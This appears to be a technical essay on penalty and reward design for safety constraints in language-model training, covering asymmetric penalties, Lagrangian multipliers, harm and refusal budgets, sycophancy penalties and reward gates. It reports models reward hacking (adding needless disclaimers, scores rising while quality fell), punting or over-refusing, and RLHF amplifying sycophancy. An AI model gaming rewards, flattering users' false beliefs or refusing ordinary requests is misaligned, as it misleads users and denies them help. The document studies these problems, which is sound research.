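*Loss aversion* is the more exact term, since it means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, with both measured from a reference point. Here the reference point is s = 0, and the ratio b/a measures the strength of the aversion. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, a gain of size x has value k₊·x^l₊ and a loss of size x has value −k₋·x^l₋. The asymmetric rule is the special case with both exponents equal to 1, k₊ = a and k₋ = b. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive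 Reinforcement Learning*, note that for people both exponents are usually below 1. People are then cautious about gains but inclined to gamble over losses, because a second loss hurts less than the first.

With exponents of 1 there is no such effect, so a gamble gets a lower average reward than a certain outcome with the same average s only if its possible scores include both positive and negative values. Advice that has s = −1 half the time and s = −3 half the time gets −10 on average, the same as advice that always has s = −2. If one severe failure is worse than several mild ones that add up to the same total, the developer needs a penalty that grows faster than the shortfall, such as its square.

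Advice with no effect lost 3.9 points to noisy measurement, also because of this aversion. Computing s from a single run makes the loss larger, because the rule then penalises the frozen model's own randomness, which the advisor may not be able to reduce.

### Scaling rewards and scaling surprises

An older method looks almost the same on paper and does something different. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a form of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning that leaves rewards alone and gives unequal weights to *prediction errors*, the differences between what the learner receives and what it expected. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version as a model of how people choose among three options. The learner keeps an estimate V of each option's value. After choosing an option and seeing an outcome, it computes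 the error δ = outcome − V and updates the estimate:

V becomes V + η₊·δ, if δ is zero or more

V becomes V + η₋·δ, if δ is negative

Let η₊ = 0.1 and η₋ = 0.5, the familiar five-to-one ratio, and start with V = 0. An outcome of +2 raises V to 0.2. An outcome of −2 then gives an error of −2.2 and lowers V to −0.9.

What does V settle at in the long run? Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that if the outcomes are independent draws from one bounded distribution and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, V converges to an *expectile*. This is the value v at which

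average amount by which outcomes exceed v = (η₋/η₊) · average amount by which they fall short of v

With equal rates, V settles at the ordinary mean. For an even chance of +2 or −2 and a ratio of five, it settles at −1.33. Bellini and colleagues connect this to disappointment aversion, an economic theory in which people judge an outcome against the value they expected from the gamble. In the asymmetric rule, a *loss* is an outcome below a fixed zero, whereas here it is an outcome below V, which changes during learning.

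The asymmetric rule differs most clearly from unequal learning rates for errors when outcomes don't vary. Advice that always has s = −2 gets −10 from the asymmetric rule. A learner with unequal rates settles on an estimate of −2, after which there are no errors to scale. If the outcomes are +6 and +2 with equal probability, none is negative, so the asymmetric rule with a = 1 values them at their mean of 4. The learner with scaled errors values them at 2.67, because an outcome of 2 is below its estimate and still produces a negative error. In the three-option task, every outcome is 0 or 1, so multiplying negative rewards by five would change nothing, but multiplying negative errors by five lowers the long-run value of an option that yields 1 half the time from 0.5 to about 0.17.

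Only scaling rewards can express a positivity requirement, because scaling errors discourages variation and can leave steady harm unpunished. In language-model training, an advantage, like an error, is a difference from a moving baseline, so multiplying negative advantages is closer to Mihatsch and Neuneier's method than to the asymmetric rule.

For some years it was unclear what their method optimised. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a heuristic that produces risk-sensitive policies but has no formal correspondence to the free energy, an established measure that averages exponentials of the outcomes. The expectile result answers the question exactly for a single gamble that the learner faces repeatedly.

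### A test with unequal rates for harmlessness

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, trained language models using a bent reward curve taken from economics. They started from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about how satisfaction depends on consumption. The first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person, and each further piece is worth less. They wanted the reward to likewise respond strongly to very low scores and weakly to scores that were already good.

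Their transformation counts any shortfall below a threshold at a fixed rate b, and a parameter γ controls how quickly extra score above the threshold loses value. With γ = 0 extra score keeps its full value, so if the threshold is zero, the transformation is the asymmetric rule with a = 1. With γ = 1 and the same threshold, a positive score s counts as ln(1 + s), so a score of 4 adds about 1.6. The curve still has a slope of 1 just above zero, so it behaves like the plain rule near the threshold.

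The policy, the helpfulness reward model and the harmlessness reward model were all copies of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. The reward was the helpfulness score plus the transformed harmlessness score, with a KL penalty of β = 0.2. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared each trained policy's answers with those of a baseline policy trained on the plain sum of the two scores. In the figures below, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no difference from the baseline.

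| Treatment of the harmlessness score (threshold zero) | Preferred as more harmless | Preferred as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| b = 2, logarithm above zero | 61% | 52% |
| b = 1, logarithm above zero | 57% | 27% |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 57% | 59% |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 33% | 60% |

The first row is the setting the researchers recommend. They report that the judge found its answers more harmless 75% of the time, excluding ties, which made up 55% of all comparisons. They chose it from 24 combinations by the average of its two win rates on validation data, where it scored 64% and the plain rule with a = 1 and b = 2 scored 63%. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from the bend at zero, and the logarithm adds little.

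The comparison with the baseline is harder to trust. The full grid of results from Maura-Rivero and colleagues includes a check on chance variation. With γ = 0 and b = 1, changing the threshold only adds a constant to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Five runs differ from the baseline only in this way. Their harmlessness figures range from 49% to 60% and their helpfulness figures from 51% to 63%. One of them, with every reward 3 points higher than in the baseline, had win rates of 75% and 52% excluding ties, the same as the recommended setting. The added constant may have disturbed the early updates, while the network that predicts rewards was still learning the shift, or the runs may have differed by chance. Either way, an improvement of this size can appear without any asymmetry. The standard errors of about one percentage point don't reflect this variation between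 runs, since they are roughly what 2,000 test questions would give for a single pair of trained models.

The fall to 33% at b = 3 is far outside that range and in the wrong direction, since a heavier penalty on negative harmlessness scores should make those scores rarer under the best policy for the measured reward. Either the training run ended far from that policy, or it did raise the harmlessness score but the judge's assessment of what is harmless differed from the reward model's. Helpfulness also collapsed in the second row, even though the logarithm reduces the reward for surplus harmlessness and so should leave more room for helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues traced this to "punting", where the model avoids the question. On harmlessness, 82% of the comparisons with the baseline were ties.

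When asked for hot dog toppings, the baseline replied with pleasantries and a statement that it was not a doctor. The researchers read such disclaimers as reward hacking, since they raise the harmlessness score of an answer that was already harmless. Setting b = 2 and leaving a at 1 doesn't remove this incentive, because a disclaimer on a harmless answer adds as much reward as before. Removing the incentive would require a lower rate above zero.

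In another test, the researchers applied the transformation to the helpfulness score instead. With a = 1, doubling the weight of negative helpfulness scores gave a helpfulness figure of 48%, and tripling it gave 51%, so penalising unhelpful answers more heavily did not make the model noticeably more helpful. Separating the effect of the rates from chance would require repeating each setting with several random seeds.

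## Fixed penalties and constrained optimisation

The rates a and b work well when the reward given up for each extra unit of compliance lies between them, but a developer rarely knows this amount before training. Constrained optimisation, the mathematics of maximising one quantity while keeping others within limits, defines the amount exactly. It also suggests that a developer who doesn't know the amount can either fix a penalty rate above any plausible value or let the training program adjust the weight until the policy just meets the requirement.

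### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The positivity requirement can be written as a limit on an average:

maximise average r, subject to average s ≥ 0

Both averages are over prompts and the policy's answers to them. Dai and colleagues trained their *Safe RLHF* models on a problem of this form. Pandit and colleagues restate it as maximising the policy's expected helpfulness while keeping its expected cost C at or below a limit d. Setting s = d − C gives the version above.

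The *Lagrangian* moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = average r + λ · average s, with λ at least zero

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise L. If average s is negative, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If average s is positive, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the average task reward. A policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

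The value of λ at the solution, λ*, is the *Lagrange multiplier*. It is the rate at which the best achievable task reward falls as the required constraint score rises. In the earlier example with r(s) = −½(s + 3)², the best compliant advice has s = 0, where the slope of r is −3, so λ* = 3. If the policy with the highest task reward already had a positive average s, the requirement would not reduce task reward and λ* would be 0.

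For any given λ, each answer receives r + λs. This is the asymmetric rule with both rates equal to λ, so a Lagrangian method has no asymmetry at any one moment and relies instead on changing λ during training.

### How the multiplier rises and falls

In each round the training program updates the policy using the reward r + λs, measures the average s of its answers, and then changes the multiplier:

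λ becomes max(0, λ − η · average s)

The step size η is a small positive number. When the policy violates the constraint on average, the average s is negative, so λ rises and the next round puts more weight on the constraint. λ falls when there is slack, because the average s is then positive. The maximum keeps λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward the policy for violations.

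In the example, the best s for a given λ is λ − 3. Suppose the policy reaches that value in every round, and λ starts at zero. The results depend heavily on the step size:

| Round | η = 0.5 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ = 0, s = −3 | λ = 0, s = −3 | λ = 0, s = −3 |
| 2 | λ = 1.5, s = −1.5 | λ = 4.5, s = +1.5 | λ = 6, s = +3 |
| 3 | λ = 2.25, s = −0.75 | λ = 2.25, s = −0.75 | λ = 0, s = −3 |
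| 4 | λ = 2.63, s = −0.38 | λ = 3.38, s = +0.38 | λ = 6, s = +3 |

With the smallest step, the policy approaches the requirement from below, violating it a little less each round. With η = 1.5 it overshoots, but the swings shrink. With η = 2, s alternates between −3 and +3 forever. Over each pair of rounds, λ averages 3 and s averages 0, but the policy does not do what the developer wanted in any round.

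This is an extreme case of a real gap in the theory. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the usual method guarantees that the average of the policies and multipliers over training converges, but not that the final ones do, even though the developer deploys the final policy. Pandit and colleagues add that nobody can sensibly average a large model's parameters over training to get round this. A real policy also takes many updates to respond to a new λ, so the multiplier can keep rising after the policy has started to improve, which makes overshooting more likely.

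### An average can hide a bad answer

Suppose an advisor writes ten pieces of advice. Nine have s = +1. The other has s = −9, which means it lowers the frozen model's chance of success by ninety percentage points. The average of s is zero, so the policy passes. The average shortfall is 0.9, and under the asymmetric rule with a = 1 and b = 5 the average constraint term is (9 − 45)/10 = −3.6. Ten pieces of advice with no effect would score zero on all three measures.

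The same offsetting happens between questions. In the earlier example, compliance lowers task reward at the margin by 0.5, 3 and 6 units on the easy, middle and hard questions. A constraint on the average over all three gives a single multiplier of about 3.17, and the best values of s are +2.67, +0.17 and −2.83. The policy meets the constraint by giving surplus help on the easy question and doing harm on the hard one. With a = 1 and b = 5, the values were +0.5, 0 and −1.

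A developer can require every answer to comply by requiring the average shortfall to be zero, because shortfalls are never negative and so cannot offset one another. In Lagrangian terms, the asymmetric rule applies a fixed multiplier of a to the requirement on the average and a fixed multiplier of b − a to the requirement on every answer.

Pandit and colleagues use a hinge penalty too, but they apply it to the average. Their system, CS-RLHF, maximises

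average r − λ · max(0, average C − d)

with a fixed λ. The gradient of this penalty has a simple form. While the average cost is above the limit, the penalty charges every answer λ times its cost, including answers that are harmless, so a very safe answer earns more than a fairly safe one. Once the average is at or below the limit, the gradient of the penalty is zero and even the most harmful answer costs nothing. The method therefore applies one rate to all answers, which is either λ or 0. Applied to the ten pieces of advice, it would leave the one with s = −9 unpunished, whereas the asymmetric rule takes 45 points from it.

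Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation. They argue that enforcing it on every answer would mean optimising against the single worst one, which would make training brittle. This is a fair objection to penalising the largest shortfall, but not to penalising the average shortfall, which counts each bad answer in proportion to how far it falls short. The argument is also in tension with one of their reasons for abandoning the Lagrangian, that adversarial prompts call for guarantees on individual answers.

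The scale of the cost affects how much offsetting can occur. The CS-RLHF cost model gives values between 0 and 1, which limits how much each harmless answer can offset. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, it takes nine answers with a cost of 0 to offset one with a cost of 1. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average is the violation rate, so the limit is the highest violation rate allowed. However, this binary cost treats mild and severe violations alike.

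### How large a fixed penalty must be

For a hinge on an average, there is an exact answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called P3O for training simulated robots to earn reward while keeping an average cost within a limit. In the notation used here, it replaces the constrained problem with

maximise average r − κ · max(0, −average s)

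If κ is at least λ*, the two problems provably have the same optimal solutions. With several constraints, κ must be at least the largest of their multipliers. In the example with λ* = 3, penalties of 4 and 400 give the same policy, and both eliminate the violation.

The proof takes a few lines. Let r* be the average task reward of the best compliant policy. For any policy at all,

average r − κ · max(0, −average s)

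≤ average r − λ* · max(0, −average s)

≤ average r + λ* · average s

≤ r*

The first inequality holds because κ is at least λ*. The second holds because subtracting a shortfall never gives a larger value than adding s. The third holds because the best compliant policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, and the Lagrangian equals r* for that policy, since either λ* or its average s is zero. Therefore no policy can score more than r* on the penalised objective, and the best compliant policy scores r* because it incurs no penalty.

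This shows that the best compliant policy is optimal, but when κ = λ*, some violating policies may be optimal too. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, one with s = +1 and task reward 0, the other with s = −1 and task reward 6. The best compliant policy gives each answer half the time and earns 3 on average, and λ* = 3. With κ = 3, a policy that always gives the violating answer also earns 6 − 3 = 3 after the penalty. If κ is above 3, the compliant policy earns more. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem with equality allowed, but their argument rules out violating policies only if κ is strictly greater than λ*.

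A squared penalty has no such threshold. Return to the curve r(s) = −½(s + 3)² and subtract w·s² when s is negative. The best value is then

s = −3/(1 + 2w)

which is −1 for w = 1, −0.27 for w = 5 and −0.03 for w = 50. It approaches zero but never gets there. The slope of s² is zero at s = 0, so the last small piece of violation costs almost nothing, while removing it still costs 3 units of task reward per unit of s. A hinge keeps its full slope right up to zero. A developer who wants a squared penalty because severe failures are disproportionately bad can add it to a hinge and keep both properties.

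Zhang and colleagues also contrast their hinge with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the boundary from the compliant side. The barrier also gives a slightly wrong solution at any finite strength, and the policy must comply before training starts.

### What the theorem assumes

The third step of the proof assumes that the best compliant policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. This is true if some policy exceeds the requirement and the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, because random mixtures of answers then fill in any gaps in the curve. But a neural network may not be able to represent every mixture, and training may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

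The theorem also concerns exact averages, whereas in practice P3O estimates the effect of an update from the previous policy's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. So κ must be larger than an unknown multiplier, but making it larger than necessary magnifies the errors. Zhang and colleagues either raise κ gradually up to a cap or standardise the advantages of reward and cost so that one fixed κ suits different tasks.

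More important for language models, the theorem covers a hinge on the average score, whereas the asymmetric rule has a hinge on each answer's score. The proof carries over if the constraint is that the average shortfall must be zero. Without a KL penalty, the constraint's multiplier is the largest gain in task reward, per unit of shortfall, that any violating answer offers over the best compliant one. With a KL penalty, the multiplier is infinite. If a policy never gives an answer that the reference model sometimes gives, starting to give it very rarely lowers the KL penalty, and the reduction per unit of probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. This is why no finite b brought violations to zero in the earlier example with a KL penalty.

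A limit on the violation rate does have a finite multiplier. In that example, the reference model violated the requirement 20% of the time, violations earned 3 extra units of task reward, and β was 1. If the developer allows violations in 10% of answers, the multiplier λ* is 3 + ln(9/4), or about 3.81. With a hinge penalty on the rate and κ above 3.81, the optimal policy violates the requirement in exactly 10% of answers.

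Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't assume a multiplier exists. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward, the best policy for their objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. This condition is sufficient for rewards between 0 and R_max, but if rewards can be as low as −R_max, as the theorem allows, the bound on λ has to be twice as large. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, λ = 10 meets the condition. A compliant answer with reward −1 then loses to an answer with reward +1 that exceeds the limit by 0.15, because the second scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In their experiments, the researchers chose a moderate λ by trial and didn't use R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the model they trained.

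### Fixed and adaptive weights in practice

The main argument for an adaptive multiplier is that developers find it easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how much harm to trade for helpfulness. An operator can say that a model may help with at most a few per cent of harmful requests, but can hardly say how many points of helpfulness one harmful answer is worth. The argument for a fixed penalty is that it has fewer settings to get wrong. An adaptive multiplier needs a starting value, a step size and usually a cap, and Zhang and colleagues found that methods of this kind were sensitive to the first two.

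P3O's own experiments favour the fixed hinge. In one task, with a cost limit of 50, P3O earned an average reward of 254 at a cost of 46. PPO with an adaptive multiplier earned 190 at a cost of 28, so it gave up reward by staying well below the limit. In a task where the robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, P3O earned 4.57 and the adaptive method 3.49, with both costs within 0.02 of the limit of 0.5. Each result comes from five random seeds, on simulated bodies rather than language models.

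Moskovitz and colleagues found the opposite in an early test on a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue conversations. They scored replies on similarity to a reference reply and on matching its intent, but each score stopped tracking quality once it rose past a certain point. They used constraints to bring both scores to those points and hold them there, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the original model. This did better than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when they trained for three times as long. They measured quality with an average of other automatic measures and used no human judges.

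To make this work, Moskovitz and colleagues squeezed the multipliers into a bounded range and updated them with little momentum, because momentum kept a multiplier high after the policy had met its constraint. Another of their constrained variants maximised both scores subject to upper limits. It performed worse, which they attribute to unstable optimisation.

The CS-RLHF results don't isolate the effect of a fixed penalty, because the cost model changed too. On 120 adversarial prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model, which had also been used to train the CS-RLHF policy, classified 106 of that policy's answers as safe, compared with 22 for *Safe RLHF*. Human evaluators also preferred CS-RLHF, but much less strongly.

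#### Several limits at once

Adaptive weights are easier to justify when there are several constraints, because the one that matters can change during training. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CAPO* using system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A language model rewrites the prompt, and the program tests each version on a frozen customer-service agent. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which rises when the best prompts exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it. The limits covered how often the agent asked for a human, how many unnecessary tool calls it made and how long the prompt was.

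CAPO met every limit in all six settings, which paired three kinds of customer service with two OpenAI models. Two methods that used a fixed score with equal weights each met every limit in one setting. This comparison is weak because nobody had tuned the fixed methods' weights, and CAPO met some limits only narrowly. In the airline setting with GPT-5 mini, its measure of excess tool use was 104.9 against a limit of 105. Meeting the limits could also mean completing fewer tasks. In the airline setting with GPT-5.1, the original prompt completed 55% of tasks but broke two limits, while CAPO's compliant prompt completed 45%.

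Dong and colleagues also trained agents directly with GRPO and fixed penalties. An agent with 8 billion parameters met all the limits only on airline tasks under the looser penalties, and only on retail tasks under the stricter ones, where it completed 2.5% of tasks. A 32-billion-parameter agent met the limits everywhere under both, but the stricter penalties reduced its task completion to between 0% and 12.5%. With the better setting chosen in each case, a version of CAPO with a trained rewriter met every limit at both agent sizes and completed between 25% and 45% of tasks with the larger agent.

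These runs are limited evidence about hinge penalties, because the fixed penalties multiplied the signed distance from each limit and so rewarded the agent for staying further inside it. In telecom, the larger agent under the stricter penalties made fewer tool calls than the reference solution, far below the limit, and completed 2.5% of tasks. That looks like the surplus compliance that equal rates on both sides of a limit encourage, and a hinge would not have rewarded it. The comparison is also between changes to a prompt and changes to an agent's weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the multipliers.

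#### Budgets for harm and refusal

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, ran a more direct comparison. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One budget capped the share of harmful requests it helped with, and another capped the share of harmless requests it refused. The second budget is necessary because a model can meet the first by refusing a lot. When Han told the untrained model to decline harmful requests, it gave harmful help on only 5% of adversarial prompts but refused 25% of harmless queries.

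Each budget had its own multiplier, with a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10. The table shows results on new adversarial prompts after 80 training steps, using a dedicated scoring model called Jev. A separate judge counted the harmful answers.

| Treatment of harm | Harm multiplier | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0 | 12.2% |
| Budget of 20% | returned to 0 | 12.0% |
| Budget of 10% | peaked at 2.0, settled near 1.4 | 7.6% |
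| Budget of 5% | 3.8 and still rising | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight | 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed weight | 1.42 | 12.0% |

A fixed weight of 2 worked about as well as the 10% budget, but Han had taken that weight from the adaptive run. Using the multiplier's final value from the start had no effect. In theory that value is the correct weight, so the most likely explanation is that such short runs end well before the policy reaches its optimum, and that the stronger pressure early in the adaptive run had most of the effect. Chance may also have played a part, since each fixed weight had only one run and the 10% budget gave 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8% over three seeds. The last of these is almost the same as the 10.0% from the run without a budget.

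Han's second finding is a reason to use adaptive multipliers carefully. The multiplier responds to the scorer's average, so an error in that average changes the effective limit. If the scorer overstates a rate by an amount e, the true rate settles at the budget minus e. An open scoring model overstated refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points, so meeting a 10% budget would have required an impossible true refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, reaching 2.8 in one run, although the policy was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests. This pushed the policy away from refusing anything and largely cancelled the effect of the harm budget.

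Both multipliers rose to the cap of 10 when Han inflated Jev's probabilities without changing their order, and fell to zero when Han deflated them, which left the budgets with no effect. A fixed penalty also works less well if zero is in the wrong place, but its weight stays at the value the developer chose. The remedy was to fit a curve that maps the scorer's output to the judge's labels, using about 200 labels per question, and to use the corrected values in the penalty and the multiplier update. With the open scorer and advantages computed as in Constrained GRPO, this cut harmful answers from 7.6% to 4.8% on average over three seeds.

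A limit that no policy can meet has the same effect as a biased scorer. When Dong and colleagues tightened the limit on tool use too far, its multiplier rose until it hit the cap. Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier that keeps rising is at least a sign that either the limit or the scorer is wrong.

### Deriving the penalty from the requirement

A developer can occasionally calculate the right penalty without any search. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, did so for *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Let A = 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and A = 0 if it corrects it. They require that reinforcement learning not make agreement more common than it was in the reference model, which is the model before this training. They look for the policy that meets this requirement and is closest, in KL divergence,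 to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

Ordinary training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), as before. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from every agreeing answer multiplies those odds by exp(−λ/β). The two changes cancel when

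λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that the policy with this penalty is the only solution.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and β = 1. Correcting answers all have a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but the tenth is charming enough to get 4. Then m₁ is about 6.36 and m₀ about 2.72, so training raises the share of agreeing answers to 50%. The penalty needed to bring it back to 30% is ln(6.36/2.72), or about 0.85. A developer who compared average rewards would have concluded that no penalty was needed, because agreeing answers average 0.4 and correcting answers average 1.

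The requirement permits whatever sycophancy the reference model already had, and the penalty has to be calculated separately for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues think this would take too much computation at scale and is unlikely to generalise to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. The single penalty controls only the average, so agreement can become more common on some prompts if it becomes rarer on others. It could differ considerably from the per-prompt penalties. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On many of the rest, the per-prompt penalty would be zero or close to it, and a shared penalty would push agreement below the reference level even though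 the requirement doesn't call for that.

Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement during training, even when the user only hints at a belief. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from a reward model's score and then picking the highest-scoring of several answers.

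## Reward shaping, gates and caps

The penalties described so far add a constraint term to the task reward. A developer can instead withhold the task reward when an answer fails a check, cap the total reward, or adjust the rewards within each group of answers. Researchers often call such changes *reward shaping*. In a narrower sense, the term means extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

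### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A badly designed bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every situation h a number Φ(h), called its *potential*, and for each step from h to h′ adds

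γ · Φ(h′) − Φ(h)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth when it comes one step later. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, exactly the same policies are optimal with the bonus as without it. The three researchers also proved a converse: for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides in a circle returns to the starting potential and gains nothing.

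When a language model writes an answer, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Again with γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole answer add up to the last potential minus the first. The theorem sets the potential to zero once the answer has ended, so every answer to a prompt x receives the same total bonus, −Φ(x).

Suppose the potential is a running estimate of how much a piece of advice will help. It is 0 for the bare question, +1.5 after the first sentence, −0.5 after the second and 0 once the advice ends. The bonuses are +1.5, −2 and +0.5, which add up to zero. A training method that assigns credit to individual sentences can use these bonuses to identify the second sentence as the harmful one. GRPO in its usual form computes one advantage from the answer's total reward, so bonuses that add up to zero have no effect.

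A constraint term can't have this form, because it depends on the finished answer. If the potential at the end were the constraint score s instead of zero, the total would be s − Φ(x), which differs between answers. Without a KL penalty, this term might leave the best answer unchanged, for instance if it already had the highest constraint score. With a KL penalty, the term always changes the best policy, because any term that differs between two possible answers changes their relative odds under π*. We therefore can't use the theorem to show that a positivity requirement is harmless to the task. The developer adds the constraint term to change the best policy, and has to accept some loss of task reward.

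### Bounded rewards

In the looser sense, shaping means passing the reward through some function before training. Fu and colleagues propose that the reward should have upper and lower limits, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, described earlier, applies the S-shaped function σ to a centred score. Centring alone only adds a constant for each prompt, so the change in the best policy comes from the curve.

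They first tested the effect of limiting optimisation. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score, but a judge preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's more often. A ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. They then compared several transformations, training each policy with PPO for one pass through the data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests.

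| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of σ, centred on the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| σ of the centred score | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score more than doubled the average answer length, from 899 for the starting model, and almost always made the answers worse. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the policy's scores rise.

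The logarithm of σ is almost a hinge penalty. Well below zero, an extra unit of score adds about one unit of reward, and well above zero it adds almost nothing. Using this function prevented the collapse seen with the raw score, but the policy ended slightly worse than the starting model. This result only loosely tests the asymmetric rule, because the hinge applied to the main reward and there was no separate constraint.

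Most of the evidence concerns PPO. Fu and colleagues think large rewards make PPO's critic unstable. In support, they report that their method helped less under GRPO, which has no critic.

The S-shaped curve suits a task reward better than a constraint score. The curve is symmetric, so a score of +3 raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.95 and a score of −3 lowers it to 0.05. A further drop to −6 reduces the reward by less than 0.05, so the policy has little reason to avoid making a harmful answer much worse.

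Bounding the task reward makes it easier to choose b. If r lies between 0 and 1, a = 0 and b = 5, then any answer with s below −0.2 has a negative total, while every compliant answer gets at least zero. In the advisor's units, advice that lowers the frozen model's chance of success by more than two percentage points cannot outscore advice that does no harm.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, deliberately change the optimum. They argue that training on a user's true preferences can give that user worse results, because the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model. In their example, 90% of the reference model's answers are politically slanted and 10% are neutral. The user values a slanted answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%. Training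 on rewards of 0 for slanted answers and 3 for neutral ones raises it to 69%, which increases the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69.

If the designer may use any rewards between 0 and B, the best choice is to give B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The correct threshold equals the average value the resulting policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the example. The limit B also restricts how far the policy can move from the reference model, and Wang and colleagues rely on this limit to prevent reward hacking. The threshold rule assumes that the user's true values are known. If the scorer makes errors, an answer mistakenly scored just above the threshold still gets the full reward.

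### Gates

A gate withholds other rewards when a requirement isn't met. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) used one to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at Meta. The task reward was the same S-shaped function of a centred score, so it lay between 0 and 1. Judges then checked each answer for faults that the reward model tended to miss, such as a wrong final answer in mathematics or a needless refusal in ordinary conversation. An answer that failed any check got zero reward.

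The trained model beat one trained with PPO by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and by 5% on a coding test. PPO's coding results fell sharply partway through training, which Xu and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. However, they also gave each type of task its own reward model, judges and training settings, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

A gate and the asymmetric rule punish different things. Suppose the task reward is a judge's grade from 0 to 10, with a = 1 and b = 5 in the asymmetric rule:

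| Advice | Asymmetric rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5, s = +1 | 6 | 5 |
| Grade 9, s = −0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Grade 9, s = −3 | −6 | 0 |
| Grade 1, s = −3 | −14 | 0 |

Under the asymmetric rule, very good advice that does slight harm scores higher than decent advice that helps. The gate prevents this, but it penalizes severe harm no more than slight harm. It also removes whatever score the answer would otherwise have received, so for the same violation, well-written advice loses 9 points and poor advice loses only 1.

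This limits what a gate can do when there is a KL penalty. The earlier reference model violates the requirement 20% of the time. If β = 1 and the task reward can't exceed 1, even a perfect compliant answer scores only 1 more than a gated one, so the best policy still violates the requirement 8.4% of the time. A smaller β would lower this figure, but a gate has no penalty term to increase.

Noise also affects gates differently from the asymmetric rule. In the earlier example with eight runs, advice with no effect appeared harmful about 40% of the time. At a grade of 7, a gate therefore takes away 2.8 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the asymmetric rule. With a hundred times as many runs, the average loss under the asymmetric rule falls to about 0.4 because the measured shortfalls become tiny, but the loss under the gate rises to about 3.4 because the measured effect is still negative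 almost half the time and any negative value closes the gate. A developer who uses a gate should therefore set its threshold somewhat below zero.

#### Partial gates

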